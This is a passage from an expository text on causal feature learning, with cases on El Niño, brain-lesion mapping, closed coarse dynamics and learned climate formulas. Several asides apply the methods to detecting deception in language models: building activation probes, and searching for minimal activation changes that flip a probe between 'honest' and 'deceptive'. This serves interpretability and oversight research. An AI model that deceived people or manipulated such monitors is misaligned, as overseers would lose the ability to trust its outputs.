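The match depends on the ocean being warm exactly half the time. If it were warm 60% of the time and influenced the wind in the same way, the observed chance of rain after x₃ would be about 0.56, which would separate x₃ from x₁ and x₂. The proof uses similar reasoning. Two states with different effects have the same observed probabilities only if the frequencies of the hidden variable's values solve a particular polynomial equation, and such solutions have measure zero.

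The condition on confounding corrects the original theorem, which held the observational partition fixed instead. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, thanks Jiji Zhang for finding the error. Two states can have equal observed probabilities because they have the same effects and the same relation to the hidden variable, or because different effects and different confounding happen to cancel out. Among cases where the observed probabilities are equal, cancellation need not be rare. Chalupka therefore assumes that it does not occur, and the saving in experiments depends on that assumption as well as on the theorem.

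In *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt lists two further assumptions, that the variables take a limited number of separate values and that the effect does not feed back on the cause. The first excludes continuous quantities such as the temperature of a gas, and Chalupka knew of no version of the theorem that covers them. Because of the second, the theorem doesn't strictly cover El Niño, since winds change the sea's temperature and the sea in turn changes the winds.

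A few hundred cases are too few to distinguish an observed probability of 0.50 from one of 0.51, so states with slightly different probabilities can end up in the same group. Such near-coincidences, unlike exact ones, occupy a nonzero volume of the space of possible distributions. Testing two or three states from each group instead of one is a precaution that takes little extra work.

For a neural network, the need for these experiments depends on what counts as a state. If x is all the activations in one layer, and later layers receive their input only through that layer, then the prompt can affect the output only through x. Nothing confounds x and the output, so observation and intervention give the same groups for all the states that prompts can produce. If x covers only some of the units, the others can be confounders, like the unmeasured ocean, because they depend on the same prompt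 and also affect the output. A probe that reads 20 units could then separate patterns that have identical effects when researchers set them directly.

### Grouping the effects too

The effect in the wind example has only two values, but a recording of many neurons has a huge number. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, therefore group effects as well as causes. Two effects y₁ and y₂ belong together if they are equally probable after every intervention:

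P(y₁ | do(x)) = P(y₂ | do(x)) for every x.

The observational version replaces do(x) with x, and a second part of the theorem relates the two in the same way as for causes.

Their example is a simulation of 100 neurons. When an image contains a horizontal bar, half of the neurons fire together in a single pulse with probability 0.8. When it contains a vertical bar, the same neurons fire in a rhythm of 30 beats per second, also with probability 0.8. The other half do not respond to the image, but they synchronise in a rhythm of their own half the time. The simulation shuffles the order of the neurons, so the recordings look much alike.

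From 10,000 images and recordings, the method recovered four groups of images (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both, neither) and four groups of recordings (pulse, rhythm, both, neither). Neither the position of a bar nor the rhythm of the unresponsive neurons affected the groups. Ordinary clustering, which groups recordings by how similar they look, would have split each true group according to that irrelevant rhythm. Researchers looking for deception in a language model face the same risk if they cluster activations by similarity alone.

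A researcher can also choose a coarser effect and merge the causes again. If the only question is whether a pulse occurs, images with a horizontal bar form one group and all other images form another. "Has a vertical bar" would be a bad variable for this effect because the probability of a pulse is 0 if the vertical bar is alone and 0.8 if a horizontal bar accompanies it. Setting this variable is as ambiguous as raising total cholesterol. Chalupka and colleagues find these coarser pairs of causes and effects by trying every way of merging the effect groups, which is feasible only when there are few groups.

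### The practical algorithm

Applying the definitions directly requires estimating P(y | x) for whole maps or recordings, which is very hard with limited data. For the El Niño data, Chalupka and colleagues replaced this estimate with a six-line procedure. It starts from N observed pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), in their case a wind map and a temperature map for each week.

1. Train a model f to predict the effect from the cause by minimising the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all the pairs. With enough data, f(x) approaches the average effect that accompanies x. They used a neural network with three hidden layers.
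2. Cluster the predictions f(x₁), …, f(x_N). The cluster that contains f(xᵢ) is the cause group of xᵢ.
3. Number the cause groups.
4. For each cause group, collect all the effects that occurred with a cause in that group.
5. For each effect y, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in each of these collections. This gives y a list of distances, one for each cause group.
6. Cluster the lists. The resulting clusters are the effect groups.

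The distances in line 5 stand in for probabilities. If the k-th nearest neighbour of an effect y is close, many similar effects occurred with that cause group, so y is fairly probable given that group. Two effects with nearly the same list of distances are therefore about equally probable given each cause group.

In the wind example, line 1 would give predictions of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and line 2 would sort them into three groups. These groups are observational, so the algorithm cannot detect that x₃ and x₄ have the same effect. It reduces the number of experiments needed but doesn't replace them. *What is Causal Feature Learning?*, the manual for the CFL software package, which implements the method, describes the same two stages, estimating and clustering. The trained software can also assign new data to the existing groups.

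Line 2 compares average effects, although the definition requires whole distributions to match. When Y can only be 0 or 1, comparing averages is enough, because the average is the probability that Y is 1. For other effects, it can merge states that differ in important ways. Suppose one wind pattern always brings 10 mm of rain, while another brings either nothing or 20 mm with equal probability. Both average 10 mm, so the algorithm would group them, though only the second causes floods. Likewise, a language model that always gives a half-true answer and one that alternates between truth and lies could have the same average honesty score.

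Chalupka and colleagues accept the risk of clustering by average effects because they think an algorithm is more likely to fail at estimating whole distributions of high-dimensional data. As a compromise, they suggest a *mixture density network*, which describes the possible effects of each x as a blend of several bell curves. A researcher would then cluster the blends instead of the averages. Chalupka used such a network on simulated data in which the cause and effect were each a single number. An average can hide a rare but serious effect, so the compromise seems worth trying in those cases even if it is somewhat less accurate.

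### Changing an image to change behaviour

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* tests the method on small black-and-white images containing a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar makes a simulated behaviour more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour, but a hidden coin toss that puts the bar in the image also makes the behaviour more likely.

In observed images, the behaviour never occurs when there is no vertical or horizontal bar. It occurs about a third of the time with only a vertical bar, two-thirds of the time with only a horizontal bar, and always with both. Grouping the images by these probabilities gives four observational groups. When an experimenter sets the image, the probability of the behaviour is 0.83 with a horizontal bar and 0.17 without one, regardless of the vertical bar, so there are two causal groups.

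Chalupka and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units to predict an image's causal group, C(x). They then used it to build a *manipulator*, which looks for the smallest change to an image that would alter the behaviour. Given an image x and a wanted group c, it searches for the image x′ that minimises

(1 − α) |C(x′) − c| + α d(x, x′).

The first term is the gap between the predicted effect of x′ and the desired effect. The second is the distance between the two images, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers checked the true effect of each altered image in the simulation, added the result to the training data and retrained the network.

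At first, almost 40% of the altered images failed to change the behaviour as the network predicted, but after twenty rounds about 6% failed. By then the manipulator was adding or removing horizontal bars, ignoring vertical ones and changing fewer of the other pixels. These results are better evidence of what the network had learned than its accuracy on observed images, because a network that relied on vertical bars could also predict the behaviour fairly well.

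They repeated the exercise with handwritten digits, using people's judgements as the effect. For each of the ten digits, a network learned to tell that digit from the others and altered 1,000 images, for example by turning a 9 into a 0. Five people recruited online looked at each altered image and typed the digit they saw, or a question mark. They then added the altered images to the training data, labelled with the majority's answer, and repeated the process. The errors fell over successive rounds while the changes grew larger, because making a person see a 9 as a 0 requires changing whole strokes, not just a few pixels.

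*Adversarial examples* are slightly altered images that a neural network mislabels but people would still label correctly. Chalupka and colleagues suggest that their procedure could be viewed as training a classifier to resist such images, because it finds changes that fool the network and corrects the resulting errors. They did not test the finished networks against deliberate attacks, so it is unknown how much protection the procedure gives.

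The same loop could improve a probe for deception. A researcher could search for the smallest change in activations that switches the probe's output from "honest" to "deceptive", make that change in the model and see whether its answers change. If they don't, the altered activations would become new training examples. The probe would then learn from the model's behaviour as well as people's labels.

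### Do exact groups exist?

Exactly equal effects also have measure zero, so the method seems to ignore one kind of coincidence while depending on another. Chalupka replies that if a system really has a macro-variable, some mechanism makes its fine-grained states interchangeable and so gives them equal effects. No such mechanism produces a chance cancellation between effects and confounding. Whether a given system contains macro-variables is then an empirical question.

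The reply works well where the mechanism is known, as in the small network that compares its inputs. In the climate or a large language model, researchers can usually hope to find only states with similar effects, not identical ones, and similarity doesn't always produce clear groups. Suppose an effect has a probability of 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60 depending on which of three states occurs, and a researcher merges states whose probabilities differ by no more than 0.05. The middle state could merge with either of the others, but those two are too far apart to merge with each other, so the grouping depends on where the researcher puts the boundary.

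Kinney and Watson (2020) also point out, in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, that a measure-zero result is reassuring only if ordinary volume is a good guide to how likely different distributions are in the real world, which the theorem does not show.

### How many groups?

The user of the practical algorithm must choose the number of groups in advance. Chalupka and colleagues used four groups of winds and four of temperatures, which they call a rather arbitrary choice, and then repeated the analysis with other numbers. Chalupka describes a more systematic approach of starting with more groups than seem necessary and merging those with similar effects.

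He tried it on a simulated study of whether the colour of people's surroundings affects how well their skin conducts electricity. In the simulation, red hues raise conductance, and latitude is a hidden confounder because warm places have both warmer colours and higher conductance. The true observational partition has four groups of hues. The procedure started with six groups and merged them into four that nearly matched the true ones. For conductance, it also started with six groups and ended with the two true ones plus a small false one at their boundary.

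In a version that began with the correct four groups, Chalupka simulated one 25-trial experiment for each. Conductance was above average in 22 and 23 trials for the two groups of red hues, and in 1 and 6 trials for the other two. Merging the groups with similar results left the correct two causal groups, red and not red.

Researchers must still decide how similar two states' effects need to be before merging them. This threshold is easier to defend than a chosen number of groups because it can be stated in terms of the effect, for example by treating differences of less than five percentage points as unimportant. The experiments must also be large enough to detect such a difference. With 25 trials each, 1 and 6 successes could easily come from the same underlying probability, but also from rather different ones.

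### Grouping by what the user cares about

Kinney and Watson object that causal feature learning ignores the user's purpose. They illustrate this with invented probabilities for age at death.

| | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Smokes another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| Does not smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

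The definitions give two results that few people would accept. They separate Marlboro smokers from other smokers because of tiny differences in risk, and they group death before 50 with death after 90 because the two are equally probable in every row.

Kinney and Watson therefore add a *utility function*, which measures how much a person values each combination of cause and effect. Their definition puts the causes with the highest expected utility in one group and all other causes in a second. With the utilities they chose, the expected utility is about 1,947 for not smoking, 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking other brands, so the two kinds of smoking belong to the same group. They group two effects only if the person values them equally whatever the cause, so early and late death stay in separate groups.

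They tested both methods on 10,000 simulated cases, and each recovered the groups its own definition implied. On the El Niño data, they used a utility function that strongly favoured sea temperatures near 26 °C. Their method then found only one distinct wind pattern, an extreme form of the westerly winds associated with El Niño.

One possible objection is that such a method merely returns the preferences somebody put in. Kinney and Watson answer that scientific discovery always serves goals, including when scientists decide which large-scale states are worth naming. That is fair but only partly answers the objection. Chalupka also regards macro-variables as specific to a task, but in his method the user expresses a purpose by choosing the effect, and the data then determine the groups. In the utility-based version, the grouping of effects doesn't depend on the data at all.

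The complaint about cigarette brands applies mainly to the exact definition, since any reasonable clustering would merge two rows that differ by at most 0.004. The complaint about age at death is more serious, but a researcher can avoid the problem by using years of life as the effect and comparing averages, or by not merging outcomes that matter differently.

Using utilities to define the groups also discards information that people may need later. Kinney and Watson's simulation groups two causes with the same expected utility even though they make different outcomes likely, and a user with other preferences would have to group the causes again. The two-group rule is particularly unsuitable for safety work. If the best response a language model can give is a correct answer, the rule puts activations that lead to a slightly clumsy answer in the same group as activations that lead to a dangerous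 lie. Grouping by effects first, and applying preferences only when deciding what to do, would put these activations in separate groups.

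## Causal feature learning tested on El Niño and on brain lesions

El Niño is a good first test of causal feature learning on real measurements because meteorologists already have a working definition to compare the result with. Chalupka and colleagues had previously tested the version of the method that groups both causes and effects, but only on simulated neurons. They argued that if El Niño is a real large-scale state and not just a convention, a method given no information about past El Niños should be able to find it in the relation between winds and sea temperatures.

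### Four wind states and four temperature states

The maps cover 1979 to 2014 and come from a *reanalysis*, which fits a climate model to the available measurements and uses it to estimate conditions where and when nobody measured them. Some of the relation between wind and water in the maps may therefore come from the model. There is one pair of weekly maps for each day, 13,140 pairs in all, so the maps for neighbouring days share six of their seven days. The wind maps show only the west-to-east part of the wind near the surface.

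The researchers chose to sort the wind maps into four groups and the temperature maps into four, and afterwards named each group based on its average map. The table gives the probability of each temperature state for each wind state.

| Wind state | Cold coastal water | El Niño | La Niña | Warm coastal water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly along the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly along the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
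| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The wind names describe departures from the average. "Westerly along the equator" means that the usual winds from the east are weaker than normal in the western part of the region, or reversed. The El Niño state occurred only with these winds, so someone who sees El Niño temperatures can be nearly certain about the winds. But three-quarters of the maps with these winds had only warm water off the American coast, so the chance of El Niño given the winds is about one in four.

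The table also shows why the method separated El Niño from warm coastal water. El Niño occurred under only one wind state, while warm coastal water occurred under three. La Niña occurred under two, so it is not simply El Niño in reverse.

To see what distinguishes the temperature states, Chalupka and colleagues matched each La Niña map with the most similar El Niño map and averaged the differences. They did the same for the other pairs of states. Getting from warm coastal water to El Niño required a strip of warm water stretching west into the Niño 3.4 region, but getting from La Niña or cold coastal water to warm coastal water did not. They call these differences "minimal manipulations", but the calculation only compares maps that occurred naturally, so it can't show what would happen if someone warmed that strip of ocean.

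### Scoring the states against the index

For each temperature map, the researchers computed how far the Niño 3.4 region's temperature was from its average for that week of the year. They then measured each state's *precision*, the share of its maps that pass a given threshold.

| | Mild (beyond 0.5 °C) | Strong (beyond 1.5 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| El Niño state | about 75% above average | about 25% above average |
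| La Niña state | about 85% below average | about 50% below average |

One sentence in the paper also puts both states above 50% for strong events, contradicting the paper's figure of 25% for El Niño. Hardly any maps in the warm and cold coastal states pass the strong threshold.

About a quarter of the maps in the El Niño state would not count as even a mild El Niño. They could be mistakes, or come from weeks when the ocean and winds behaved as in an El Niño but the temperature in one box had not risen enough. Both count as errors in the score. The score also applies the threshold to single weeks, whereas NOAA uses a three-month average, so some disagreement with the official record of El Niños is inevitable.

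Precision doesn't account for the El Niño maps left out of a state. Suppose 3,000 maps pass the mild threshold and a state contains 1,000 maps, of which 750 pass. Its precision is 75%, but it contains only a quarter of the El Niño maps. A state containing only one map, from the peak of a strong event, would score 100%. This matters even more for rare behaviour in a language model, where a group of activations could come almost entirely from lies and still leave out most of the lies the model tells.

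### Changing the number of states

The choice of four states was arbitrary, so Chalupka and colleagues repeated the analysis with every number of states from 2 to 16, for both winds and temperatures. No group matched El Niño or La Niña well when there were only two or three states. With more than four, precision stayed high and rose slowly.

Each best-matching group lay entirely inside the one before, so the algorithm was dividing the El Niño state into smaller parts. We would expect the rise in precision if the best-scoring part is the core of strong events. Climate scientists have proposed several types of El Niño that all fall under NOAA's definition. The subdivisions might correspond to some of these types, or they might just reflect the strength of events. The paper leaves this question for later work.

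### Comparing with ordinary clustering

*K-means* is a standard method that sorts data into a chosen number of groups by overall similarity. On the same data, with 4 to 16 groups, it never matched El Niño and La Niña more precisely than causal feature learning did. With few groups, other differences between the maps were more prominent than El Niño. Clustering the wind and temperature maps jointly didn't find El Niño either.

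A small example in the paper shows how ordinary clustering and causal feature learning can disagree. Let X be a random number that falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, and let Y be another such number, independent of X. Ordinary clustering finds two clumps of X, two clumps of Y and four clumps of pairs. But knowing X gives no information about Y, so causal feature learning puts all values of X in one group. The four clumps are real features of the data, but they don't result from any effect of X on Y.

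### Shuffling the data

In another check, the researchers shuffled the wind and temperature maps in time, which removed any relation between them, and again asked the algorithm for four states of each. It had to return four wind states, but each occurred with the four temperature states in almost the same proportions, roughly 8%, 40%, 25% and 27%. The first figure varied only between 7.5% and 8.4%. By the method's definition, these four wind states are one state, because which of them occurs makes no difference to the probabilities of the temperature states.

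Anyone using the method should make this comparison, because the number of groups in the output isn't evidence that the groups differ. A researcher who asks for 20 groups of activations will get 20, even if they all lead to the same behaviour.

The shuffled data also show that the algorithm needed the relation between temperature and wind to find El Niño and La Niña, and did not find them merely because such maps are uncommon. In the shuffled data, it could group temperature maps only by how often similar maps occur. None of the resulting groups contained a large share of El Niño or La Niña maps, for any number of states from 4 to 16.

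Shuffling is a lenient test, however, because it also removes the seasonal pattern. Winds and sea temperatures both change over the year, which could make the rows in the table of probabilities differ even if neither affected the other. A stricter test would pair the winds of one year with the temperatures of another, keeping the dates aligned. Any relation that remained would come from the seasons, and comparing it with the original result would show how much of the original relation the seasons don't explain.

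### How much of this is causal?

The table of winds and temperatures is consistent with westerly winds helping to cause El Niño. As the researchers acknowledge, it is equally consistent with warm water changing the air pressure and therefore the winds. Without a time lag, the data cannot distinguish between the two directions of causation. An unmeasured third factor could also affect both the winds and the temperatures.

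Chalupka and colleagues nevertheless state that two wind patterns in the same group are guaranteed to have the same effect on the temperature state. They base this on the Causal Coarsening Theorem, but the claim is too strong. The theorem applies to exact groups in systems without feedback, and the algorithm produced approximate groups from a system with feedback. In the paper's own check, asking for 16 wind states instead of four split the wind patterns more finely according to the temperatures they predict, so the groups in the four-state version must contain patterns with different predictions.

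They suggest that a better test would be to change the winds in a detailed climate model from the easterly equatorial state to the westerly one and see whether El Niño becomes more likely.

People also gave the method more help than the word "unsupervised" in the paper's title suggests. No one labelled the El Niño weeks, but the researchers chose the equatorial Pacific, the west-to-east wind and the sea surface temperature, all already part of the standard account of El Niño. They then recognised the result as El Niño because an index for it existed. If the algorithm had returned an equally good state that nobody had named, it would have failed the same scoring.

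A search for deception in a language model would lack both advantages of the El Niño study. Researchers don't know which layer to examine, whereas the study could focus on the equatorial Pacific, and they have no agreed index of deception. The study is good evidence that grouping by effects can recover a known variable where grouping by similarity does not, but weaker evidence that people could recognise an unknown one.

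### Brain lesions as causes

Frederick Eberhardt and the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs led the project that produced the CFL software package. The project's Caltech web page, *Causal Feature Learning*, suggests using the package to derive variables such as personality from brain data and to relate them to groups of answers on questionnaires. *Unsupervised mapping of causal relations between brain and behavior* (2023) applies the method to brain damage.

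In the lesion study, the fine-grained cause x is a map of a patient's *lesion*, the area of the brain that a stroke or other injury has destroyed, and the effect y is the patient's performance on tests. Two lesions belong to the same group if each pattern of test results is as likely with one lesion as with the other. The lesion data are closer to experimental data than the El Niño data are, because the damage came from outside the brain's normal working and before the tests, so the problems that the tests measure, such as difficulty naming objects, did not cause it.

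Neuroscientists have long studied patients with brain lesions to work out what parts of the brain do. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, say the usual aim is to find areas where damage is associated with a particular impairment. They see an advantage over brain scans of healthy people, which can show that an area is active during a task but not that the task requires it.

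The most common approach to lesion mapping examines one brain region at a time. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), which connects lesion mapping with the study of language models, describes a typical procedure. For each type of patient error, a separate regression relates the number of errors to the amount of damage in each region. The researchers then shuffle the patients' scores 400 times to see how strong a relation chance would produce, and correct for having tested many regions.

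### Regions that share an artery

When a stroke blocks a blood vessel, all the tissue that vessel supplies is at risk together. *Multivariate analysis is sufficient for lesion-behaviour mapping* argues that region-by-region mapping is inaccurate for this reason. As an invented example of how the error arises, suppose that regions A and B share an artery and that only damage to A causes difficulty in naming objects.

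| Damage | Patients | Patients who have trouble naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 32 |
| A only | 10 | 8 |
| B only | 10 | 1 |
| Neither | 40 | 4 |

Of the 50 patients with damage to B, 33 (66%) have trouble naming objects, compared with 12 (24%) of the 50 without it. B looks important for naming although it plays no part. Shuffling the scores would not expose the mistake, because the association between B and naming is real and much stronger than chance would be likely to produce. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, by Mah, Husain and colleagues, concludes that the standard method puts functions in the wrong place for this reason, and that only methods that consider the whole pattern of damage at once can solve the problem.

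Causal feature learning is such a method. The rates for the four patterns in the table are 80%, 80%, 10% and 10%, so it would form two groups, one with damage to A and one without. An ordinary regression that includes both regions would also get this right. *Multivariate analysis is sufficient for lesion-behaviour mapping* disputes the claim that the anatomy of lesions biases even methods of this kind and that researchers need an explicitly causal approach. In the example above, multivariate analysis is sufficient.

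Grouping whole patterns has a clearer advantage when one region can compensate for damage to another. Suppose naming fails in 80% of patients when both A and B are damaged and in 10% otherwise, with the same numbers of patients as before. A regression that adds the contributions of A and B predicts failure in 38% of patients with damage to only one region, almost four times the true rate. Grouping by effects puts those patients with the undamaged ones, because both fail at the same rate. A regression with an extra term for joint damage would do equally well, but someone would have to think of adding it, and with many regions there are too many combinations to list.

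The number of combinations also makes causal feature learning difficult. If each of 50 regions is either damaged or intact, there are about 10¹⁵ possible patterns, so two patients in a study of a few hundred will rarely have the same one. The algorithm therefore depends on its first step, in which a model predicts the test results for each lesion from patients with somewhat similar lesions. If the artery always damages A and B together, no method can determine from these patients which of the two matters.

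### Grouping the test results

Lesion anatomy can make separate abilities look like one. A few underlying factors seem to account for most of the cognitive problems patients have after a stroke, and *The low dimensionality of post-stroke cognitive deficits* (Sperber, Gallucci and Umarova, 2023) attributes this to lesion anatomy.

Suppose, in the same example, that damage to B causes trouble with reading at the same rates as damage to A causes trouble with naming, and that the two problems arise independently for any given pattern of damage. Among patients who have trouble naming objects, 61% also have trouble reading, compared with 32% of the others. Someone who looked only at the test scores might infer a single language ability, although the two abilities depend on different regions.

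Causal feature learning should do better, because it groups results by which lesions produce them, but most patients don't help to distinguish the results. "Trouble with naming only" and "trouble with reading only" are equally probable after damage to both regions (16% each) and after damage to neither (9% each). Their probabilities differ only in the 20 patients with one damaged region, where the result that matches the damage has a probability of 72% and the other 2%. For many years neuropsychologists preferred to study single patients who had lost one ability and kept another. Sperber and colleagues note that these researchers considered problems occurring together less informative. The probabilities here support that preference, and a large study in which few patients have isolated damage may group the tests worse than a small study of patients chosen because they have it.

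### What unrandomised damage permits

The groups that the method finds are observational, even though each lesion is in some sense an intervention, because strokes aren't assigned at random. Older people may have different strokes from younger people and also do worse on memory tests for other reasons, such as damage elsewhere in the brain. Patients too ill to be tested are also missing from the data.

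If the conditions of the Causal Coarsening Theorem hold and the groups are accurate, two lesions in the same group very probably have the same effect on the tests. Lesions in different groups may have different effects, or they may have the same effect but occur in different kinds of patients. Researchers can test the same ambiguity about wind patterns in a climate simulation, but they can't ethically cause lesions in volunteers. They can instead compare patients of similar age, education and general health, though this controls only for recorded differences.

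The tests also need to specify the time since the stroke. In *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, Seghier and Price (2023) recommend treating a symptom as a profile that changes over time, and asking whether a pattern of damage raises its probability. A patient may be unable to speak a week after a stroke but speak well a year later. Two lesions that have the same effect after a week could belong to different groups after a year if patients recover from only one of them.

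In an artificial neural network, a researcher can switch off unit A, unit B or both, choosing at random, and run the same prompts through an intact copy for comparison. This removes the need to match patients and avoids the problem that brain regions supplied by the same artery tend to be damaged together. The problem of separating effects returns if the researcher only observes the network, because some units are usually active on the same prompts.

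## Checking that coarse variables predict their own future

Forecasters want to predict next month's state of the Pacific from this month's without tracking every patch of water. They can do this if their coarse variable has *closed dynamics*, which means that its present value is enough to predict its next one. Adding the fine detail or the variable's earlier values would not improve the prediction.

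### A chain with four states

Suppose a system has four fine-grained states, and a researcher merges a₁ and a₂ into group A, and b₁ and b₂ into group B. At each step, a system in either a₁ or a₂ moves to group B with probability 0.3, so someone who knows only that the system is in A can give the right probability of leaving. If b₁ and b₂ also share a probability of leaving B, the coarse variable is closed, which means that its current value determines the probabilities of its next value, though not necessarily the next value itself.

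Now suppose the system still leaves A with probability 0.3 from a₁, but with probability 0.1 from a₂. It enters A at either state with equal probability and stays in that state until it leaves A. Just after it enters, the probability of leaving is 0.2. If it is still in A ten steps later, it is probably in a₂, and the probability of leaving has dropped to about 0.115. Earlier coarse values therefore help predict the next one, so the dynamics are not closed.

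In a different version, the system picks a₁ or a₂ afresh, with equal probability, at every step it spends in A. The probability of leaving A is then 0.2 however long the system has been there, so earlier coarse values don't improve the prediction. The probability is still 0.3 from a₁ and 0.1 from a₂, but a researcher can detect this difference only by observing or setting the fine-grained state, not from the record of As and Bs alone. Checking for closed dynamics therefore takes two comparisons, one that adds earlier coarse values to the prediction and one that adds fine detail.

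Adding another variable sometimes solves the problem. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues give the example of a pendulum. Its position alone doesn't predict its next position, because it could be swinging either way, but position and momentum together do. An observer who cannot measure momentum can work it out from earlier positions.

### Weather as noise

Multiscale modelling is the study of how to represent what a coarse model leaves out. Hasselmann (1976), in *Stochastic climate models*, divided the climate system into fast weather variables x, which change over a few days, and slow climate variables y, such as sea surface temperature, which change over months or years:

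dx/dt = u(x, y), dy/dt = v(x, y).

Earlier climate models replaced v with its average over the weather, ⟨v⟩. This leaves an equation in y alone, but most of the simple models of this kind settled into a constant climate unless something outside, such as sunlight, changed. Hasselmann kept the departures from the average, v′ = v − ⟨v⟩, and treated them as random kicks. For a single climate variable that stays close to its normal value, the result is

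dy/dt = −λy + v′,

where y is the departure from normal and λ is the rate at which departures fade.

The model needs only the overall strength of the weather's combined effect on the sea temperature, not a record of individual storms, because the weather goes through many nearly independent states before that temperature changes noticeably. Researchers can estimate this strength from a few weeks of weather data and then use it for much longer periods. Hasselmann compared the ocean to a large particle that drifts as much smaller ones strike it.

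Without the fading term, the variance of y would grow in proportion to time, and Hasselmann calculated that within about a century ice cover would change by as much as it does in an ice age. The term makes the variance level off, with slow swings larger than fast ones. Frankignoul and Hasselmann (1977), in *Stochastic climate models, Part II*, applied the model to the upper ocean and concluded that short-lived weather could explain large, long-lasting departures from normal sea surface temperature.

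A closed variable can still be hard to predict. Hasselmann scored a forecast by dividing the predicted change by √(change² + error²), where the error is the typical size of the random part. He calculated this for the change from today's climate and again for the difference from the long-run average, and kept the lower score, so a forecast of "no change" or "average" scored zero. If y starts one standard deviation from normal, the score peaks at 0.5, when y's expected distance from normal has halved. Because y is closed, more detail about today's ocean would not raise that score.

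The method depends on a large gap between the two time scales and on including every slow variable. IOW's *Red noise*, a lecture page from a German marine research institute, points out that the model treats the ocean as passive and leaves out its own dynamics. Those dynamics matter for El Niño because warm water below the surface can take months to affect the surface. Surface temperature alone, like the pendulum's position, therefore leaves out part of the state.

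### Learned formulas for clouds

A typical climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes about 80 km wide, too large to show individual clouds. It uses a formula, called a *parametrisation*, to estimate the clouds' average effect from the conditions in each box. The formula is meant to close the coarse dynamics, so that the model can predict the boxes' future conditions from their current ones without tracking individual clouds.

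Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, trained a neural network to replace the formula for how droplets and ice form, grow and disappear. They trained it on 12 days of a global simulation with 5 km boxes, averaged up to 80 km. The network uses the pressure, temperature and six forms of water in a box to predict how fast the temperature and water are changing. In an earlier offline test, which gave the network the correct conditions each time, its predictions explained more than 74% of the variance.

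Coupling the network to a climate model is much harder, because the network's output changes the conditions it receives at the next step. A formula that fits single steps well can still fail over many steps. Suppose a quantity shrinks by 5% at each step, but the learned formula makes it grow by 1%. The formula explains 99.6% of the variance in the next value. But after 500 steps, the true quantity has almost vanished, while the simulated one is 145 times its starting size.

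*climt-paraformer* (2026), a study of learned formulas for convection (rising warm air), describes an extreme case in which a simple network without constraints crashed the simulation almost at once. Other networks in the study used information about earlier steps, which can make up for missing variables. Including steps from too far back worsened both the offline fit and the stability.

Sarauer and colleagues had to make several changes to keep their coupled model stable. They removed physically impossible training examples, prevented the amount of water from becoming negative and limited how far a single step could overshoot. Because most rates are close to zero, they also added two million examples of extreme rates, but found that too many extremes made the simulation unstable again. The final version ran for ten simulated years and reproduced the observed climate about as well as the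 conventional formula, but it did not reduce the model's long-term errors.

*Beyond the Training Data* (2025) describes a different safeguard. The network also predicts its own error, and the climate model relies more on a conventional formula when that predicted error is large. Several combinations of network and formula did better than the formula alone, for example on rainfall statistics.

Offline accuracy is still useful evidence. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) took networks from a public competition, all trained offline, coupled them to a climate model, and found unprecedented skill on several measures. But the coupled simulations shared some errors, and their results varied with the random seed used in training. Researchers who propose a macro-variable for a brain or an AI system should likewise let the coarse model run on its own predictions for many steps and compare the result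 with the system's actual behavior.

### Small circuits inside large networks

Neuroscientists have long used *mean-field models*, which replace each population of similar neurons with its average activity and describe how the averages influence one another. This works if the neurons in a population behave alike. In the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, single neurons respond to mixtures of many things, so it isn't obvious which neurons to average together.

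Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, learn the averages and their interactions together. Let y be the activity of all the neurons, x the activity of a few hidden nodes, u the inputs and z the behaviour. Their model is

y = Qx, dx/dt = −x + f(wx + w_in u), z = w_out x.

The matrix Q spreads each node's activity over many neurons, w describes how the nodes influence one another, and f replaces negative values with zero. Fitting the model means choosing all the matrices so that x reproduces both the neural activity and the behaviour.

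The first test used an artificial network of 50 units trained to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. A fitted circuit of eight nodes explained 96% of the variance in new trials. In this circuit, each cue suppresses the nodes for the other feature, so the irrelevant feature has little influence on the choice.

If the circuit is exact, its nodes have closed dynamics, meaning that activity that starts in the part of the activity space that Q describes stays there, and the other directions contribute nothing. The large network's connections W then have to satisfy QᵀWQ = w. This is a demanding check because Langdon and Engel had fitted w to the activity alone. They also changed connections in the large network and confirmed the effects on behaviour that the small circuit predicted. They stress that a good fit alone would not have shown that the mechanism was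 right.

In recordings from monkeys doing the same task, the researchers found a similar suppression of irrelevant information, which earlier correlation-based methods had largely missed. Nobody has the monkeys' matrix of connections, so the evidence in monkeys consists of the fit to the recordings and the resemblance to the artificial network.

### Cognitive states in a worm

Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues combine closed dynamics with the requirement of equal effects in a method they call *neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modelling*. They define a cognitive state as a group of neural states that meets two conditions. *Behavioural causal consistency* is the requirement that total cholesterol failed, with behaviour as the effect: each behaviour must be as probable after setting one state in the group as after setting any other. *Dynamic causal consistency* applies the same rule to the next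 cognitive state. If X is the neural state, C the cognitive state, and x₁ and x₂ any two neural states in the same group, then for every cognitive state c,

P(C(t+1) = c | do(X(t) = x₁)) = P(C(t+1) = c | do(X(t) = x₂)).

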